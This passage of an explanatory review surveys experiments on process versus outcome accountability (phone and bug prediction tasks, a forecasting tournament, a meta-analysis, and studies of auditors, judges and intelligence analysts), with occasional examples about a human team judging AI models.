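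Outcome accountability also gives people a reason to do better but no guidance on how. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. They told participants that answering "honours" if at least two of the grades were A's, and "not honours" otherwise, would be right 70% of the time. Participants who expected evaluation and payment for accuracy broke this rule more often than the control group and did worse. Someone who breaks the rule at random in a fifth of cases will be right only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

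This experiment shows that pressure for results can make people abandon a good method, but few experts have a rule whose success rate they know in advance. The argument about stress is also mostly indirect. According to De Langhe, nobody had yet directly tested why outcome accountability does harm.

Experiments also differ in what they count as outcome accountability. Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, distinguishes two versions. In a negotiation experiment by Chang and colleagues, outcome-accountable people had to write a report defending the deal they had reached. In an investment experiment by Dalla Via and colleagues, they expected to be judged only on their results and had nothing to explain. When process-accountable people do better than people who have nothing to explain, the benefit could come from having to explain anything at all, rather than from having to explain a method.

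*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter, describes most real systems as evolving mixtures of process and outcome accountability. Laboratory experiments mostly compare the pure forms, which makes it easier to see the effects of each but harder to predict how people will respond to a manager who cares about both. Sluga defends such artificial designs as a fairly cheap way to try out forms of accountability that organisations might be reluctant to test themselves.

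### Better probabilities without better accuracy

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality*, tested both kinds of accountability in experiments. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, process accountability improved calibration in the first experiment and discrimination in the second, but did not improve accuracy. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found that process-accountable people used irrelevant information more often, which fits the earlier evidence on dilution.

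Calibration can improve without a visible gain in accuracy because it is often a small part of the total error. One can split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by assigning the overall rate to every case. In the earlier example of 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous, it is 0.32. The forecaster who gives 20 models a 90% chance of being dangerous and the other 80 a 2.5% chance has no calibration error and a discrimination of 0.245, so their score is 0.32 − 0.245 = 0.075.

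If this forecaster sorted the models in the same way but overconfidently said 99% and 1% instead, the Brier score would worsen only to about 0.079. Even if accountability removed this overconfidence entirely, researchers comparing Brier scores could easily miss the improvement among the ordinary differences between participants. The improvement could still matter to a manager, because someone who released all 80 models given a 1% estimate would expect fewer than one to be dangerous, when two are.

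Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found that people held accountable for their decision process were better calibrated and more consistent than people held accountable for the outcome. Greater consistency would help the AI team if it has to judge many similar models, because a model's classification should not depend on the day the team looks at it.

### Adding up clues and remembering cases

Process accountability may help some ways of thinking but not others. De Langhe gives the example of two experts who must predict how well a new mobile phone will sell. One reasons that a long battery life will help sales and awkward software will hurt them, so the phone should do moderately well. The other makes the same prediction after remembering a similar phone that did moderately well a few months ago.

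Psychologists describe the first expert's method as cue abstraction, which means working out how much each clue matters and adding up the effects:

ĵ = k + Σwᵢxᵢ

Here ĵ is the estimate, k is a starting value, xᵢ is the value of clue i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a phone's popularity starts at 1 and rises by 3 points if the phone is red, 2 if it is tall and 1 if it has five buttons. A red, wide phone with five buttons then gets an estimate of 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 5.

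The method of the expert who remembers a similar phone is called exemplar memory. It compares the new case with remembered ones and gives more weight to those that resemble it. The similarity between a new case p and a remembered case q is

S = exp(−hΣ|xₚᵢ − x_qᵢ|)

The sum counts how much the two cases differ across all the clues, and h sets how quickly similarity falls with each difference. If h is 1, someone who remembers three phones would compare them with the red, wide phone with five buttons as follows:

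| Remembered phone | Differences | Similarity | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, tall, five buttons | 1 | 0.37 | 7 |
| Red, wide, four buttons | 1 | 0.37 | 4 |
| Blue, wide, four buttons | 2 | 0.14 | 1 |

The estimate is the average of the three popularity scores, weighted by similarity:

(0.37 × 7 + 0.37 × 4 + 0.14 × 1) / (0.37 + 0.37 + 0.14) = 4.8

This is close to the 5 that adding gives, even though the person has not worked out what any single feature is worth.

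Adding up the clues fails when the effect of one clue depends on another. Suppose the least and most elaborate phones are both unpopular, and those in between sell well. A red case then helps a plain phone and hurts an elaborate one. If these effects cancel out, the best adding rule gives red no weight, although colour matters for every phone. Someone who remembers how particular phones sold can still predict their sales correctly.

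The AI team's evidence may show that the model does better with more time, which matters a great deal if an attacker can supply that time and very little otherwise. A scoring sheet that awards separate points for "improves with time" and "attackers have resources" would not capture the connection.

### Experiments with phones

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies with undergraduates that tested whether process accountability helps people add up clues but not remember cases. None of the studies included a group with no accountability.

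In the first study, 131 students predicted the popularity of eight phones designed for elderly people, on a scale from 0 to 8. They saw each phone 15 times and learned its popularity after each prediction. For some students, popularity was the sum of separate effects of colour, shape and number of buttons. For the others, it depended only on how these features were combined. Process-accountable students expected an interview about their strategy, and outcome-accountable students expected an evaluation based only on their accuracy. All of them signed a form allowing the researchers to show their evaluation to instructors and other participants.

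On the additive task, process-accountable students' errors were about 0.2 points smaller than those of outcome-accountable students (t(127) = −2.67, p < 0.05); the average error across both groups was 1.37. On the complex task, the kind of accountability made no reliable difference (t(127) = 0.51). Process-accountable students reported thinking more systematically on both tasks, but students who reported more systematic thinking were more accurate only on the additive one.

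A second study, with 87 students, produced the same pattern. On the additive task, the average error on a scale from 0 to 10 was 2.46 for students under process accountability and 2.73 for those under outcome accountability. Process accountability helped students who did poorly on a short visual puzzle test of analytical ability. Those who did well were equally accurate under either kind of accountability. Process accountability may therefore have prompted weaker reasoners to do what stronger ones already did.

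The last study looked more directly at how people made their predictions. The researchers gave 86 students an additive task with four features and showed them 11 of the 16 possible phones during training. They fitted the adding formula and the remembering formula to each student's predictions, then checked how well each formula predicted the student's answers for the five unfamiliar phones. Process-accountable students again made smaller errors (1.38 against 1.71). Among students who described themselves as less inclined to analytical thinking, the adding formula also fitted the predictions of process-accountable students better. The kind of accountability had no reliable effect on how well the remembering formula fitted.

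The studies provide good evidence that process accountability works better than outcome accountability on additive tasks. The result for complex tasks is harder to interpret because the students learned little. In the first study, their average error on the complex task was 2.35 points. Someone who answered 4.7 every time would have had an error of about 2.3, before counting the random noise the researchers added to the scores. In the second study, the students' average error was 3.41, and a constant answer would have had an error of about 3.4 before noise. The students did improve during both tasks, and these averages include their early attempts. But we cannot infer from people who have barely learned a pattern how accountability affects an expert who knows hundreds of cases.

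de Langhe and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why companies so often judge staff on results, since many business problems are complex. However, outcome accountability was never better than process accountability in these studies. At most they show that a company dealing with complex problems might lose nothing by judging results, and could save itself the trouble of interviewing people about their methods.

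### Experiments with bugs

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that process accountability would push people toward adding up clues, which would make their judgments of toxic bugs worse on a complex task and better on an additive one. They tested 144 people on the complex task and 110 on the additive one.

Accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to explain some of their judgments, but not which ones. In the first experiment, they explained 20 of the 250 training judgments. They had to explain their reasoning well enough for another person to reach the same estimate, and the closer that person came, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. Another group in this experiment only had to say how much each feature contributed to the total, so that the researchers could separate the effect of justifying a judgment from the effect of putting it into words.

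After training, everyone judged new bugs without having to explain anything. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated which method each person was using:

| Task | What participants did in training | People | Average error on new bugs | Used mainly adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Justified some judgments | 49 | 6.2 | 24 |
| Complex | Stated each feature's contribution | 47 | 5.7 | 17 |
| Complex | Explained nothing | 48 | 5.5 | 21 |
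| Additive | Justified some judgments | 55 | 6.2 | 43 |
| Additive | Explained nothing | 55 | 5.8 | 48 |

Nearly everyone else relied mainly on remembered bugs, and a few seemed to be guessing. On the complex task, people who used memory were clearly more accurate, so a shift toward adding would have reduced accuracy. But having to justify some judgments did not reliably change people's methods or their accuracy on either task.

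The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor was 0.18 for errors on new bugs in the complex task, so the data were about 5.6 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. It was 0.09 for the additive task, so the data were about 11 times as likely if justification made no difference as if it improved accuracy.

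These results are stronger evidence against a benefit than against a small harm. People who had to justify themselves did slightly worse on both tasks. For new bugs in the additive task, the researchers tested only whether these people did better. A test for a difference in either direction during training on that task gave a Bayes factor of 0.56, which is too close to 1 to be conclusive.

In the first experiment, people's confidence fell slightly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, just after they had justified a judgment, but not on the judgments before or after it. People who only stated each feature's contribution did not become less confident. Writing reasons for someone else may have made people notice how little they could explain, without giving them a better way to judge.

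The explanations were also a poor guide to who judged the bugs most accurately. Raters scored how much useful information each explanation contained. These scores had almost no relation to accuracy at the end of training in the first experiment and only a weak, unreliable one in the second (correlations of 0.03 and 0.16, ignoring their direction). Participants often described the bug without explaining why it was more or less toxic. They gave reasons about 70% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the second.

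The demand for reasons may have been too weak to change how people thought. In the first experiment, participants who had to give reasons were asked for them after only 8% of judgments, and they never expected to meet whoever read their explanations. An interview might have put them under more pressure. Everyone, including those who did not have to explain anything, also earned money for accurate estimates. The experiments therefore mainly show that asking for occasional explanations adds little when people are already paid for accuracy.

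### What the comparison group can show

The results of the two sets of experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared process-accountable people with different groups. De Langhe and colleagues used outcome-accountable people, and Hoffmann and colleagues used people who did not have to explain anything.

In the phone study with four features, errors averaged about 1.4 under process accountability and 1.7 under outcome accountability. If people who answered to nobody would also have averaged 1.4, then outcome accountability increased errors and process accountability had no effect, so an organisation that wanted better judgments could simply stop judging results. If they would have averaged 1.7, then process accountability reduced errors and outcome accountability had no effect, so the organisation would have to start asking about methods.

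Hoffmann and colleagues think that harm from outcome accountability may explain most of the difference. They cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, and DeCaro and colleagues' experiment with filmed participants, as evidence that process accountability does not make people more accurate than an unaccountable group on tasks with simple rules. Their own experiments cannot settle the question, because every group was paid for accuracy. If the payments did the same harm as outcome accountability, having to give reasons did not undo it.

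Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) used a design that can separate the effects of process and outcome accountability. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* (Self, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) reports that participants watched 30 recorded interviews and rated the answers to one question. Some expected to justify their procedure to the experimenters, some expected their ratings to be compared with experts' ratings, some expected both, and some expected neither. Brtek and Motowidlo then compared the ratings with supervisors' assessments of the interviewees' performance. Process accountability made the ratings more valid, and outcome accountability made them less valid.

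Process accountability can therefore help in its own right, at least on some tasks. In this experiment, it seems to have worked by making people more attentive, which the researchers judged from behaviour such as posture and note-taking. An inattentive person can miss many things during an interview. In the bug experiments, one picture showed everything relevant, so closer attention may have revealed little. If this explanation is right, process accountability should help the AI team most when there are long records of the model's behaviour to read, and least when all the evidence is already in a short table.

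Brtek and Motowidlo's study is one of the few to include people who expected to be evaluated on both their methods and their results. De Langhe and colleagues left open whether also judging results would cancel the benefit of judging methods. Researchers later examined this question in a forecasting tournament.

### When people can choose the result they want

Accountability may also affect whose interests a decision serves. Suppose a fund manager can place a bet with a client's money, with a 40% chance of gaining $50 and a 60% chance of losing $50. The bet loses $10 on average, but if the manager keeps a fifth of any gain and pays nothing toward a loss, the manager earns $4 on average.

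Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied simulated investment decisions involving a conflict of interest. Some participants expected to explain to the experimenter how they had made their choice, and others expected to explain the outcome they anticipated. According to Self and colleagues, outcome accountability increased self-serving choices and process accountability reduced them. Process accountability seems to have worked by making participants feel less powerful.

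This evidence concerns conduct more than accuracy, because a manager can understand the odds perfectly and still choose the bet. It also differs from Lu and colleagues' finding that neither kind of accountability reduced the self-interest bias. People are often unaware of that bias, whereas a manager can easily see that a bet benefits the manager at the client's expense, and can imagine having to admit it.

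Holding people to a target can cause a different problem if they can meet it without judging any better. In an experiment by Self and colleagues, 297 business students played managers screening job applicants. Students who expected to answer for following a fair procedure based their recommendations mostly on qualifications and showed no bias for or against any group. Students who expected to answer for increasing diversity favoured women and minority applicants, especially when the white men in the pool were better qualified. They also resented management more.

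Self and colleagues point out that these instructions do not match process and outcome accountability exactly, because they also specified what counted as a fair procedure or a good result. A company might have good reasons to want a more diverse workforce, and the students did pursue the goal it had set. But they could do so by looking at the photographs, without reading the applications any more carefully.

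## Process and outcome accountability in a forecasting tournament and in pooled studies

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compares process, outcome and hybrid accountability on questions whose answers were not yet known. The test ran for ten months, much longer than the laboratory experiments.

### How the tournament worked

The experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015 as part of a forecasting competition sponsored by a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Chang and colleagues recruited 1,850 people through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Nearly all had a university degree, and 39% had taken part the year before, so they had more relevant experience than the students in most laboratory experiments.

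The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015, or whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities, could add written reasons, and could change their forecasts until the question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest worked in teams. The effects of accountability did not reliably differ between these two groups, so the researchers combined the groups.

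Everyone first took 90 minutes of online training in methods that had improved accuracy in earlier years, such as checking how often similar events had happened. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned people to outcome, process or hybrid accountability. They told the outcome group that only accuracy counted. They told the process group that only the quality of their method counted, and that bad luck on a question could not hurt their scores. For the hybrid group, method and accuracy each counted for half.

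The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it rewarded behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. For people working alone, these were making more forecasts per question, including more links in their written reasons, opening more news stories on the site, and writing more comments that they marked as useful. The forecasters knew roughly how the researchers had chosen these behaviours but not which ones they were, so it was hard to do things just to raise their scores.

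The other half came from peers, who were trained forecasters not competing with the participants. They rated the participants' written reasons from 1 to 5 for how useful they were and how insightfully they applied the training. The raters saw neither the writer's name nor the probability the writer had forecast. Each set of reasons received about 11 ratings on average, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters.

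### Accuracy

To compare the groups, Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts of everyone in a group and scored the average as if it came from one forecaster. They also recorded how often the raters changed their own forecasts after reading someone's reasons:

| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led the rater to update |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
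| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The process group was reliably less accurate than the outcome group (t(134) = 3.60) and the hybrid group (t(134) = 2.91). The difference is modest. On a two-answer question, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 63% would score 0.28, and one who always gave it about 59% would score 0.33.

The difference was smaller still among individual forecasters. Process-accountable forecasters had slightly worse Brier scores than outcome-accountable ones (t = 2.14), but the two groups did not differ reliably when the researchers used plain errors instead of squared ones. Hybrid-accountable forecasters did about as well as outcome-accountable ones on both measures.

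The groups' average forecasts might differ more in accuracy than their members' individual forecasts partly because averaging helps most when people make different mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 40% and another gave it 80%. Their individual Brier scores average 0.40, but their average forecast of 60% scores 0.32. Two forecasters who both said 55% would also score about 0.40 each, but averaging their forecasts would not improve their score. Process-accountable forecasters may have made more similar mistakes because they were all trying to follow the same guidelines. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

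The outcome group's lead over the process group grew with time. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones (t = 3.31 for the change). The lead of the outcome group's average forecast also grew between the opening and closing of a question. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to do better at first and outcome accountability to overtake it, but the early process lead never appeared. They had reasoned that process accountability would help early by steering people toward proven methods, and that outcome accountability would help more as people found out what worked.

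The process group's results are surprising because its members had the strongest incentive to use the methods from the training. In all three groups, people who reported using these methods more often were more accurate. But a behaviour can accompany accuracy without causing it. People who follow the news closely update their forecasts because they have learned something, but a forecaster can also update just to get a better process score. An AI developer could make the same mistake by grading all its evaluators on how many tests they ran because the best ones had run the most.

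Feedback may also explain part of the gap. Outcome-accountable people received accuracy scores about three times a month on average. Process-accountable people saw examples of good written reasons for the first three months, then received monthly ratings of their own. They learned how the questions turned out but had to work out their own accuracy.

### Passing knowledge to others

Process accountability improved how well people explained their forecasts. Raters updated their own forecasts about 106 times per thousand readings of process-accountable people's reasons, compared with 82 times for outcome-accountable people's reasons. Across all groups, 85% of updates made the rater's forecast more accurate, and the average gain per update did not reliably differ between groups. Process-accountable people therefore seem to have put more of what they knew into a form that others could use. If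 they had only learned to write more impressively, the additional updates should have been less useful.

Tournament forecasters under hybrid accountability, who were judged on both their methods and their results, forecast about as accurately as those judged only on results, and their reasons were almost as persuasive as those of people judged only on methods. Researchers had reason to fear a worse outcome, because people who face two standards may concentrate on one and neglect the other, or delay their decisions. Chang and colleagues tried only an equal weighting of the two standards, so another mixture could work better or worse.

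This is encouraging for decision records, which have to help later readers as well as their writers. If the AI team expected a reviewer to assess both its reasoning and its predictions, it might write a more useful record without judging the model less accurately.

### The forecasters who answered to nobody

The average forecast of a group with no accountability scored 0.41, much worse than any accountable group's. Chang and colleagues conclude that accountability improved forecasting, and estimate that outcome accountability helped about twice as much as process accountability. The evidence for this is weak because the unaccountable forecasters had come to the tournament through press coverage of earlier years, had met fewer entry requirements and used a separate platform. They also received no training and no feedback on their methods or results.

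The lack of training probably made little difference, because outcome-accountable people forecast about equally well with training (0.28) and without it (0.27). The lack of feedback could matter more, because people who never find out how they are doing have less chance to improve and may lose interest.

The paper is inconsistent about how people were assigned to the unaccountable group. It first says that the researchers randomly divided the people recruited through press coverage between this group and a separate outcome-accountable group, which scored 0.28. Later it says that assignment to the unaccountable group was not random. If the first account is correct, comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of outcome accountability, feedback and about 15 minutes of training. On either account, the researchers did not randomly assign people between no accountability and process accountability,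 so the tournament cannot show whether process accountability made forecasters better or worse than no accountability would have.

Chang and colleagues also warn that their setting made it unusually easy to learn from results, because forecasters faced more than 130 questions with clear answers and received prompt feedback. It is uncertain whether outcome accountability would work as well where people have fewer chances to learn. The AI team, for example, may judge only a few models a year.

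The researchers also had only one chance to design each kind of accountability, so the experiment compares only these particular versions. Better guidelines, or more detailed feedback on how well people applied each one, might have helped the process group. An organisation could easily build a worse form of outcome accountability or a better form of process accountability.

### Sticking to the rules and straying from them

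Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied a possible reason why neither process nor outcome accountability is always better. Participants learned to make predictions from several clues in a task that involved chance. Process accountability made them follow the rules too closely, and outcome accountability made them depart from them too often.

Following a rule and departing from it can both be mistakes. Someone who departs at random from a rule that is right 70% of the time, like the one for predicting honours, will be right less often. But someone with a sense of when the rule fails might depart from it in 20 of 100 cases, including 12 that the rule gets wrong. This person will gain 12 right answers and lose 8, for a total of 74 instead of 70.

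Outcome accountability should therefore help most when people can learn to recognise when a rule fails, and the tournament gave forecasters many chances to do so. If a rule's remaining errors are due to chance, nobody can predict them, and departing from the rule only adds errors. Patil and colleagues conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend on how good the prescribed rules are and how much of the uncertainty is irreducible.

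In two further studies, they found that a group's norms can weaken these effects. Norms that focused on the self reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, and norms that focused on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability. In *Punctuated incongruity* (2014), Patil and Tetlock argue on theoretical grounds that organisations should sometimes combine an accountability system with values that oppose it, because the conflict can prompt people to rethink their assumptions. For example, an AI developer that judges its team on following the test procedure might also praise people who say when the procedure does not fit a model.

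Patil's (2014) dissertation, *Systemic incongruity*, adds a field study of working supervisors. Supervisors preferred employees who conformed when their workplace combined process accountability with collectivist values, and employees who deviated when it combined outcome accountability with individualist values. When the values and the accountability system conflicted, supervisors had no clear preference. The study did not test whether the employees they preferred made better decisions. All of this work comes from a small group of collaborators who also ran the tournament, so tests by other researchers would be useful.

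### What accountability tells people about trust

In their handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock argue that people also take a demand for justification as a sign of what their evaluators think of them. Asking someone to help others understand a decision suggests curiosity, while requiring them to defend it suggests suspicion. The two requests may differ by only a few words, and this difference can arise under either process or outcome accountability.

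Differences in how respected participants felt could have distorted the laboratory results. Process-accountable participants usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. Outcome-accountable participants often expected only a bonus or a comparison with the right answer. If they felt less respected, they may have tried less hard, and process accountability would then look better for a reason unrelated to whether people answer for methods or results. Researchers could test this by giving both groups an equally friendly interview.

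Patil, Vieider and Tetlock also point out that laboratory participants usually did not know which methods the evaluators approved of. Organisations tend to have official procedures, so their employees do know. In Tetlock's theory, process accountability then means answering to an audience whose views are known, and the easiest response is to follow the procedure. If the decision turns out badly, the employee can say they followed it. This may be why process accountability looked better in laboratories than in the tournament, where forecasters knew which guidelines the researchers favoured.

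The choice between process and outcome accountability can depend on trust. In a 2013 study described in the chapter, managers tended to favour outcome accountability for people they distrusted, apparently because they thought results were harder to fake than effort. American liberals were more likely to want outcome accountability for corporate managers responsible for equal opportunity in hiring, and conservatives were more likely to want it for public school teachers.

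Evidence of cheating did little to change participants' minds. When they read that teachers judged on test scores had secretly adjusted the scores, most liberals blamed the system and wanted to judge teachers on their methods instead. Most conservatives concluded that teachers needed even stricter outcome accountability. When corporate managers had manipulated figures on the advancement of minority employees, the two sides swapped arguments, with conservatives blaming the system and liberals calling for stricter outcome accountability.

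Process accountability can also signal distrust if people think their employer is watching them because it doubts they can choose a sensible method themselves. The chapter cites research in which monitoring that conveyed distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy. It suggests explaining whom a procedure protects and giving people a fair hearing when they depart from it. The chapter bases these suggestions on research about fairness and motivation at work, and presents them as hypotheses about accountability.

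### Pooling nine experiments

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments that compared the two kinds of accountability directly. They measured each difference in standard deviations. A negative number means that people did better under outcome accountability, and a positive number means that they did better under process accountability:

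| Tasks | Experiments | Average difference | 95% interval | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | −0.09 | −0.21 to 0.03 | 96% |
| Complex | 6 | −0.48 | −0.62 to −0.33 | 92% |
| Simple | 3 | 0.96 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 84% |

Neither kind of accountability was reliably better overall. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks and process accountability on simple ones, by a large margin. Sharon and colleagues therefore recommend outcome accountability for nurses in demanding settings such as intensive care, although none of the experiments included health workers.

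The averages hide very different results. Heterogeneity, or I², estimates how much of the variation between experiments is more than chance would produce. It comes from a statistic called Q, which measures how far the results lie from their average. If the experiments differed only by chance, Q would be about 8, one less than the number of experiments. Here it was 180:

I² = (180 − 8) / 180 = 96%

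Dividing the tasks into simple and complex barely reduced this figure for the complex ones. Most of the differences between the results of those six experiments must have some other, unknown cause.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the pooling method, which weights each experiment by its precision, does not allow for real differences between experiments. Dividing the width of each interval by √(1 − I²) roughly corrects for this. The interval for complex tasks then runs from about −0.99 to 0.03, so it no longer excludes zero. The interval for simple tasks runs from about 0.36 to 1.56, but it is based on only three experiments.

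The division into simple and complex tasks is questionable. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity, and their ratings agreed closely. No task received more than 1 on any aspect. According to the article, a task counted as complex if its average rating was 2 or 3, which would make all nine tasks simple. The researchers seem to have used the total of the three ratings instead, so a task needed only 2 out of a possible 9 to count as complex.

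Some of the classifications are also odd. Inventing ideas for new products received the lowest possible rating, perhaps because the experiment only counted the ideas. The phone experiments were designed to compare an additive task with a complex one, but they appear as a single complex task. Two experiments on predicting job applicants' performance fell on opposite sides of the cutoff because their totals differed by one point.

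The article's table of experiments also contains errors. Its group sizes add up to 1,362 people, but the total in the text is 1,080. The second of two entries for a study by Davis and colleagues has groups of 207 and 215 people, the same numbers as the entry for the forecasting tournament. The table also lists nobody in the process-accountable group of Brtek and Motowidlo's interview experiment. If the second Davis entry had 90 people, like the first, and the missing group had 50, the total would be exactly 1,080. The mistakes may therefore be only in the table. The interval for complex tasks supports this, since it is about as wide as one would expect with 90 people in that Davis entry and wider than one would expect with 422.

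Even with those corrections, roughly 800 people contributed to the result for complex tasks, and 422 of them came from the tournament, so the result does not independently confirm what the tournament found. Sharon and colleagues included only the tournament participants who forecast alone, leaving out 806 who worked in teams under the same two kinds of accountability. The two Davis entries also appear to be first and second attempts at the same simulation, probably by the same people, which would make them less informative than two separate experiments. The analysis leaves out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, whose results favoured process accountability, because their article did not report the necessary figures.

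Process-accountable forecasters fell further behind as the tournament became familiar. Chang and colleagues' explanation, that people judged on results are freer to change their methods as they learn, fits this pattern better than Sharon and colleagues' does. Sharon and colleagues suggest that complex tasks already take up most of people's attention, so monitoring their own methods as well overwhelms them. They expect practice to ease this burden, so process-accountable forecasters should have caught up.

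## Accountability among auditors, judges and intelligence analysts

Most participants in experiments on accountability have been students whose answers could not affect their careers. Auditors, judges and intelligence analysts have trained for their work, follow written standards and can lose a promotion or a job by judging badly. Their training may already have removed some of the errors that accountability corrects in students.

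### Errors of effort and errors of knowledge

Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, sorted biases by cause. An effort-based bias occurs when people could judge correctly but do not work hard enough. A knowledge-based bias occurs when they lack the necessary information or method, or cannot ignore something they know. Accountability mainly makes people work harder, so it should reduce only effort-based biases. Expecting questions may send a member of the AI team back to read the last test logs after skimming them, but it will not teach the team how attackers get into power networks if nobody on it knows.

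Kennedy tested this idea on the recency effect, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever evidence comes last. Auditors and business students judged whether a company was likely to stay in business. As in the murder-trial experiment, the order of the evidence should not have mattered. Accountability reduced the recency effect among the students, but the auditors hardly showed the effect even without accountability. Cushing and Ahlawat (1996) did find a recency effect among practising auditors, and it disappeared when the auditors had to document their reasons.

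In a 1995 study, Kennedy examined the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty people have in judging as if they did not know how something turned out. It affected both auditors and students, and accountability did not remove it. Someone who reviews the AI team's record after an attack would face the same difficulty, however conscientious they were. Requiring the reviewer to explain how the opposite outcome could have come about may work better. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, cite evidence that people show less hindsight bias when they have to do this.

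Accountability can also make professionals abandon a useful tool. Ashton (1990) had auditors predict corporate bond ratings from financial ratios, some with the help of a formula, and compared their answers with the real ratings. Having to justify their answers, receiving feedback and having the chance to win a prize each improved the performance of auditors without the formula. Auditors with the formula did not benefit, apparently because pressure to do well tempted them to try to beat it. Ashton (1992) used a similar task and found that justification and a formula could each improve accuracy. However, auditors at work usually know which procedures their evaluators favour, while people in the 1992 experiment did not, as *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* points out.

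*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart, 2016) reports that supervisors gave an auditor a worse evaluation when a justified investigation of a suspicious figure found no misstatement, although the decision to investigate was equally sound either way. If one in five justified investigations finds something, an auditor who always investigates when the evidence calls for it will disappoint the supervisor four times for every success, and may learn to ignore small warning signs. Managers of an AI team could teach a tester the same lesson by giving them a poor evaluation for delaying a launch by a week to check an odd result and finding nothing wrong.

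### Judges who write their reasons first

Judges often have to give written reasons for their decisions. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, mention two ways this is supposed to help: writing the reasons may make judges deliberate more, and having them in writing makes judges more accountable to readers.

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing down reasons reduces bias among serving Chinese judges. Liu exposed some of the judges to material designed to give them negative feelings toward a defendant. Some had to write down their reasons before deciding the case, while others went straight to the decision. A judge's feelings about a defendant should not affect the decision whatever the law requires, so the experiment could detect bias without a known correct verdict. The negative material had significantly less influence on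 the judges who wrote their reasons first.

These judges wrote their reasons before they had a decision to defend, like the students in the 1989 experiment who wrote their thoughts before rating their attitudes. The result therefore supports writing reasons before deciding, and is weaker evidence about judges who decide first and then draft an opinion. It also does not separate Katz and Zamir's two explanations. The judges may have thought more carefully because they were writing, because they expected someone to read what they wrote, or both.

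In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) again ran experiments with serving Chinese judges. They first confirmed that factors outside the law could influence decisions, then examined how judges justified the results in their written reasons. Judges could use a range of legal techniques to make a biased decision look like an ordinary one.

The two studies are compatible, because writing reasons first can weaken a bias without removing it, and a judge who remains biased can still write a respectable opinion. Sound legal reasoning therefore does not show that the judge was impartial. The AI team can similarly choose which of several reasonable tests to call decisive. However, both studies come from the same country and share an author, and an experimental case puts less pressure on a judge than a real one.

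### Missed threats and false alarms

Intelligence analysts answer to critics whose complaints change. Critics accused US agencies of failing to connect the dots after the attacks of September 2001, then of connecting too many after American forces found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong".

An intelligence agency that has missed a threat may respond by requiring less evidence before it issues a warning. It then raises more false alarms, which damage its reputation. To repair that reputation, it may require more evidence, which makes it more likely to miss the next threat. Its analysts may be no better at interpreting evidence at the end of this cycle than they were at the start.

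Suppose that an agency watches 200 authoritarian governments, of which 100 will collapse. Signs of trouble are stronger on average in the governments that will collapse, but the two groups overlap. If the strength of these signs follows a bell curve in each group, and the averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart, the agency will make about the following numbers of mistakes. The last two columns show what it could achieve if better methods or information moved the averages 2 standard deviations apart:

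| Evidence required for a warning | Missed collapses | False alarms | Missed collapses with better analysis | False alarms with better analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little, after criticism for a missed threat | 7 | 50 | 7 | 31 |
| Moderate | 23 | 23 | 16 | 16 |
| A lot, after criticism for a false alarm | 50 | 7 | 31 | 7 |

Both swings raise the total number of mistakes from 46 to 57. A swing can still be right if one kind of mistake does more harm. Requiring little evidence instead of a moderate amount prevents 16 missed collapses but adds 27 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed collapse does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. But an agency caught in the cycle changes how much evidence it requires in response to the latest criticism, possibly without anyone having estimated the harm. Better analysis would help regardless of which mistake the agency's critics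 mind more.

Opinion of a single decision can also reverse. After 2001, commissions urged the intelligence agencies to share more information, and the CIA drew criticism for staying out of SIPRNet, a network shared by several agencies. The CIA's decision looked wise in 2010, after an army private stationed in Iraq downloaded thousands of confidential documents from the network and passed them to WikiLeaks.

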